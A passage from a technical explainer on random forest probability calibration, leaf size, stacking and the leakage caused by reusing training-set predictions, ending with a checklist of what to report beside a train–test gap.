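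The study also measured calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The calibration slope is the slope of a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted probability. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread, a lower slope means they are too extreme, and a higher slope means they are too close together. Median slopes ranged from 1.1 to 19.4 on training data and from 0.45 to 2.34 on test data. The correlation between the two across the 192 combinations was −0.11, so training calibration was not a useful guide to test calibration.

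Test AUC and calibration slopes were generally higher with the larger leaves, and the study advises against fully grown trees for estimating probabilities. The right leaf size depends on the data. Tuning by log loss gave a minimum leaf size of 8 patients for the ovarian data, 261 for the head injury data and 591 for the stroke data. On the last two, the forest with a minimum leaf size of two had done worse than logistic regression. All 48 simulated relationships were logistic, without interactions between features, so larger leaves may help less where risk changes abruptly.

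#### Depth, more trees and recalibration

In *Random forest calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier use a worked example to explain why tree size matters so much for probabilities. They split the expected Brier score of a single tree into noise, grouping loss and calibration loss. Grouping loss arises because a leaf gives the same probability to cases with different risks, and calibration loss arises because a leaf with few examples estimates its probability badly. Their Brier score sums the squared errors for both classes, so it is twice as large as the one used above.

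| Tree | Noise | Grouping loss | Calibration loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.38 |
| Split until every leaf has one class | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.29 | about 0.75 |

The fully grown tree predicts only 0 or 1, so it does worse than a tree that ignores the inputs. Averaging many trees corrects much of this problem. In experiments with simulated data, trees of intermediate depth did best, and increasing the number of trees from 5 to 50 to 500 improved the probabilities at each step.

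Shaker and Hüllermeier also compared forests on 30 real two-class data sets. The top group on accuracy, log loss and Brier score included both a forest with tuned settings, including depth, and one with the software's default settings but five times as many trees. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. So fully grown trees, the default in that software, can give good probabilities if there are enough of them. In their simulations, tuning helped most when the classes overlapped heavily and there were few features. Both conditions are common in medical risk prediction, which may be why the medical study found more reason to avoid fully grown trees.

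An analyst can also recalibrate a trained forest by fitting a function that adjusts its probabilities to improve them. In a simulation where the true probabilities were known, Shaker and Hüllermeier found that the tuned forest came closer to those probabilities than any recalibration method they tried, even when recalibration used as many extra examples as training did.

### Training predictions used in a later step

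A perfect fit also causes problems when a later step uses the model's predictions for the examples the model was trained on. Those predictions contain the labels, so the later step learns from information that will not be available for new cases.

A hospital may want to flag patients whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold. Among the training patients in the ovarian calculation, any threshold between 0.07 and 0.71 separates malignant from benign perfectly. If the hospital chooses 0.4, it will flag none of the new patients, who all have a predicted risk of about 0.2. The threshold has to come from held-out or out-of-bag predictions. *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting* reports a threshold of 0.23, chosen from out-of-bag predictions. At that threshold the forest flagged 24 per cent of patients, twice the 12 per cent who had been verbally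 aggressive, and classified 74 per cent of all patients correctly. These figures are probably slightly too good, because the same out-of-bag predictions were used to choose the threshold and to evaluate it.

**Stacking.** A stacked model trains a second model to combine the predictions of several members. Suppose the shopper stacks the boosted trees, with 87.9 per cent held-out accuracy, and a nearest-neighbour rule with 82 per cent. On the training mangoes, the nearest-neighbour predictions match the labels exactly, so the second model learns to trust them completely. The stack then has 82 per cent accuracy on new mangoes, about 6 points less than the boosted trees alone. The remedy is to train the second model on held-out predictions:

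1. Divide the training data into five folds.
2. For each fold, train every member on the other four and predict the labels of that fold.
3. Train the second model on these predictions, which now cover every training example.
4. Retrain the members on all the training data.

Recalibration is stacking with a single base model, and Shaker and Hüllermeier warn that fitting the recalibration on the training data can introduce bias. They cite a comparison in which out-of-bag predictions generally worked better than a separate calibration set, because using them leaves more data for training.

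**Causal estimates.** Researchers who estimate the effect of a treatment often use machine learning to remove the influence of other factors. They use patients' features to train one model that predicts the outcome and another that predicts who receives the treatment. They subtract each model's predictions from the actual values and regress the leftover outcomes on the leftover treatments, and the slope is the estimated effect.

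If both models interpolate, nothing is left over and the regression has no data to work with. Partial memorisation is more dangerous, because it produces a plausible but wrong estimate. Suppose the outcome model puts a weight *h* on a patient's own outcome, the treatment model puts a weight *g* on the patient's own treatment, and both spread the remaining weight over many similar patients. The leftovers shrink by factors of 1 − *h* and 1 − *g*, so

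estimated effect ≈ true effect × (1 − *h*)/(1 − *g*)

With *h* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.2, the estimate is half the true effect. Researchers prevent this by splitting the sample so that the models predicting a patient's outcome and treatment never train on that patient, which makes both *h* and *g* zero. Curth argues that researchers should keep splitting the sample, because the evidence that interpolation can be harmless applies only to new inputs.

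**Inputs that recur.** If a hospital records only age group, sex and smoking status, many patients will share the same combination. When 20 per cent of patients with a given combination are readmitted, a model that has seen one such patient and copies the outcome will be wrong, on average, for 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of later patients with that combination. Predicting no readmission would be wrong for only 20 per cent. Adding trees cannot remove this error, because most of the trees train on the same single patient. Larger leaves can, because they combine that patient with similar ones. Held-out accuracy will reflect this error if combinations recur as often in the held-out data as in use.

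### What to report beside a gap

- The training score and the held-out score from which the gap was calculated, with the name of the measure.
- The held-out score of a simple baseline, such as logistic regression or always predicting the most common class.
- The number of independent cases, how the analyst divided them, and how duplicates and repeated records were handled.
- The paired difference in held-out score from the next best model, with a standard error that allows for overlapping training sets.
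- The settings tried for each model, and the data used to choose between them.
- Log loss or the Brier score, and a calibration slope on held-out data, if anyone will use the probabilities.
- The score on data from a later period or another site, if the model will be used there.
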